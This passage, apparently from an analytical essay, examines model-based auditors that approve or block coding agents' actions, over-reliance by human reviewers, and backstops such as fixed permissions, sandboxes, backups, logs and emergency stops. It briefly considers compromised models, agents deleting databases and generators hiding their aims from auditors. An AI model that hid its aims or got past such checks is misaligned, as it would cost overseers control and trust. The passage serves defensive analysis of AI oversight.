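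Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The expected-harm rule supports human review for the database, because the probability of harm was still far too high after the auditor's "allow". But most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, so one more approval prompt would add little. To be useful, reviews would have to be rare, and the reviewer would need to know what the database contains and who uses it.

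Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, assumes that a model may already be compromised. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports his seven rules for companies, which he sums up as "trust the model the least". He argues that companies should treat models as they would any powerful insider, and that an authorised person must always be able to stop one mid-task. According to Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*, the recommendations also include tamper-proof activity logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures.

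An emergency brake works best against harm that builds up over time, such as an agent deleting customer records one by one. It can't stop a command that wipes a database before anyone reads the alert. Stopping an agent can also do damage if it leaves a database half converted to a new format, so the company needs to plan how to undo unfinished work.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) recommends that policymakers distinguish proved guarantees from measured reliability and from untested expectations. The auditors' recall figures are measured reliability, and they apply only to the kinds of cases in the tests. The expectation that the same auditors would stop a generator that hides its aims is untested.

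### Whether an auditor creates false assurance

An auditor could make a company less safe if people rely on it too much. In an invented example, a careful reviewer catches half of all faults in code changes. The company adds an auditor that catches 30%, about the recall GPT-5.6 Terra achieved in Dong's tests. If the reviewer stays just as careful and the two miss faults independently, the share of faults that get through falls from 50% to 35%. But if the reviewer stops reading because the auditor has already approved the code, that share rises to 70%. The company is worse off than with no auditor if the reviewer starts catching fewer than about 29% of faults. If the two tend to miss the same faults, a smaller drop in the reviewer's attention would leave the company worse off.

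There is some evidence that attention does fall. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that the company was already starting to see people rely on it as proof that code was safe to deploy, and warned that people could lose their scepticism. Trębacz also worried that people would produce so much code that they no longer understood it, which would make the auditor's mistakes harder to notice and repair.

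OpenAI tracks how many problems remain after review, and Trębacz said that over-reliance was not yet a prominent problem by that measure. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI itself, without published figures, and they can't include faults that nobody has found yet.

Over-reliance can also lead people to give the generator more work. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes, though some of them may have been more productive anyway. If an auditor halved the harm per change but a company then made three times as many changes, total harm would rise by half.

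The usual reply is that without an auditor, there is often no review at all. Anthropic's figures from June 2026 support this: 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same pattern at OpenAI, where frequent approval requests push people to give Codex full access or write rules that allow far too much. Both companies have an interest in promoting their auditors, but the settings show what users did.

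The reply is convincing for routine commands. Auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, so the auditor would be an improvement even if people stopped paying attention altogether. The reply is much weaker where a company already has careful reviewers, as in the invented example. Such a company should measure how many faults its reviewers catch before and after it introduces the auditor, for example by planting known faults in a few changes and removing them before release.

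### What has to stand behind the auditor

An auditor will sometimes allow a harmful action, so other safeguards have to limit the damage, and they should not depend on the same judgement. A second language model may misread the same command, but a database will refuse a deletion from an account without delete permission, whatever either model concludes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes the general point that a guardrail remains probabilistic if a language model writes or carries out its rules, while ordinary access control can give guarantees.

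Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) advises companies never to let AI make access-control decisions. It also recommends "least agency", giving an AI system only the abilities it needs for its job. Taken literally, the advice on access control conflicts with Auto-review, in which a model decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues accept that they gave up some determinism so that the auditor could consider the user's intentions. A company can combine the two approaches by using fixed permissions to set the outer limit and letting the auditor decide only within it.

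OpenAI uses a similar combination for its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that keep Codex in a sandbox and can't be overridden by users. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks known bad ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Other rules let common read-only commands run without approval and can block dangerous commands. If the auditor wrongly approves an upload to a forbidden site, the network policy can still stop it.

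Being able to undo an action can matter even more than the auditor. If the company can restore the database from a backup, the harm from deleting it might fall from 10,000 hours of work to 50. At a 1% probability, the expected harm is then half an hour, less than the hour that the deletion would save, so the rule allows it even without an audit. The backup cuts the expected harm by a factor of 200, compared with about six for the auditor's "allow". But the backup helps only if the company has tested that it works and the generator can't delete it too. It also doesn't undo leaks, and although the company can cancel a stolen password, it can't recall customers' medical records once someone has copied them.

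Logs help people notice harm, stop it and find the cause. An ordinary security log might show that a program deleted a file, but not what the user asked for. OpenAI also records users' requests, approval decisions, the results of commands and blocked network connections. When a security alert arrives, an AI system examines these records and passes its analysis to the security team. The generator must not be able to edit the logs, and someone has to respond quickly enough to limit the harm.

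A named person should answer for the result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues that the impossibility of a perfect guardrail doesn't relieve individuals or institutions of responsibility. The named person could be the engineer who asked for a code change, or whoever runs a production database. They don't have to approve every command, and requiring that would bring back the inattention that auditors are meant to remedy. But they should decide which actions the generator may never take, and tell the auditor how much harm a mistake could do, because the auditor can't tell from a delete command how important the database is. They also need access to the logs and the authority to stop the generator and revoke its permissions.
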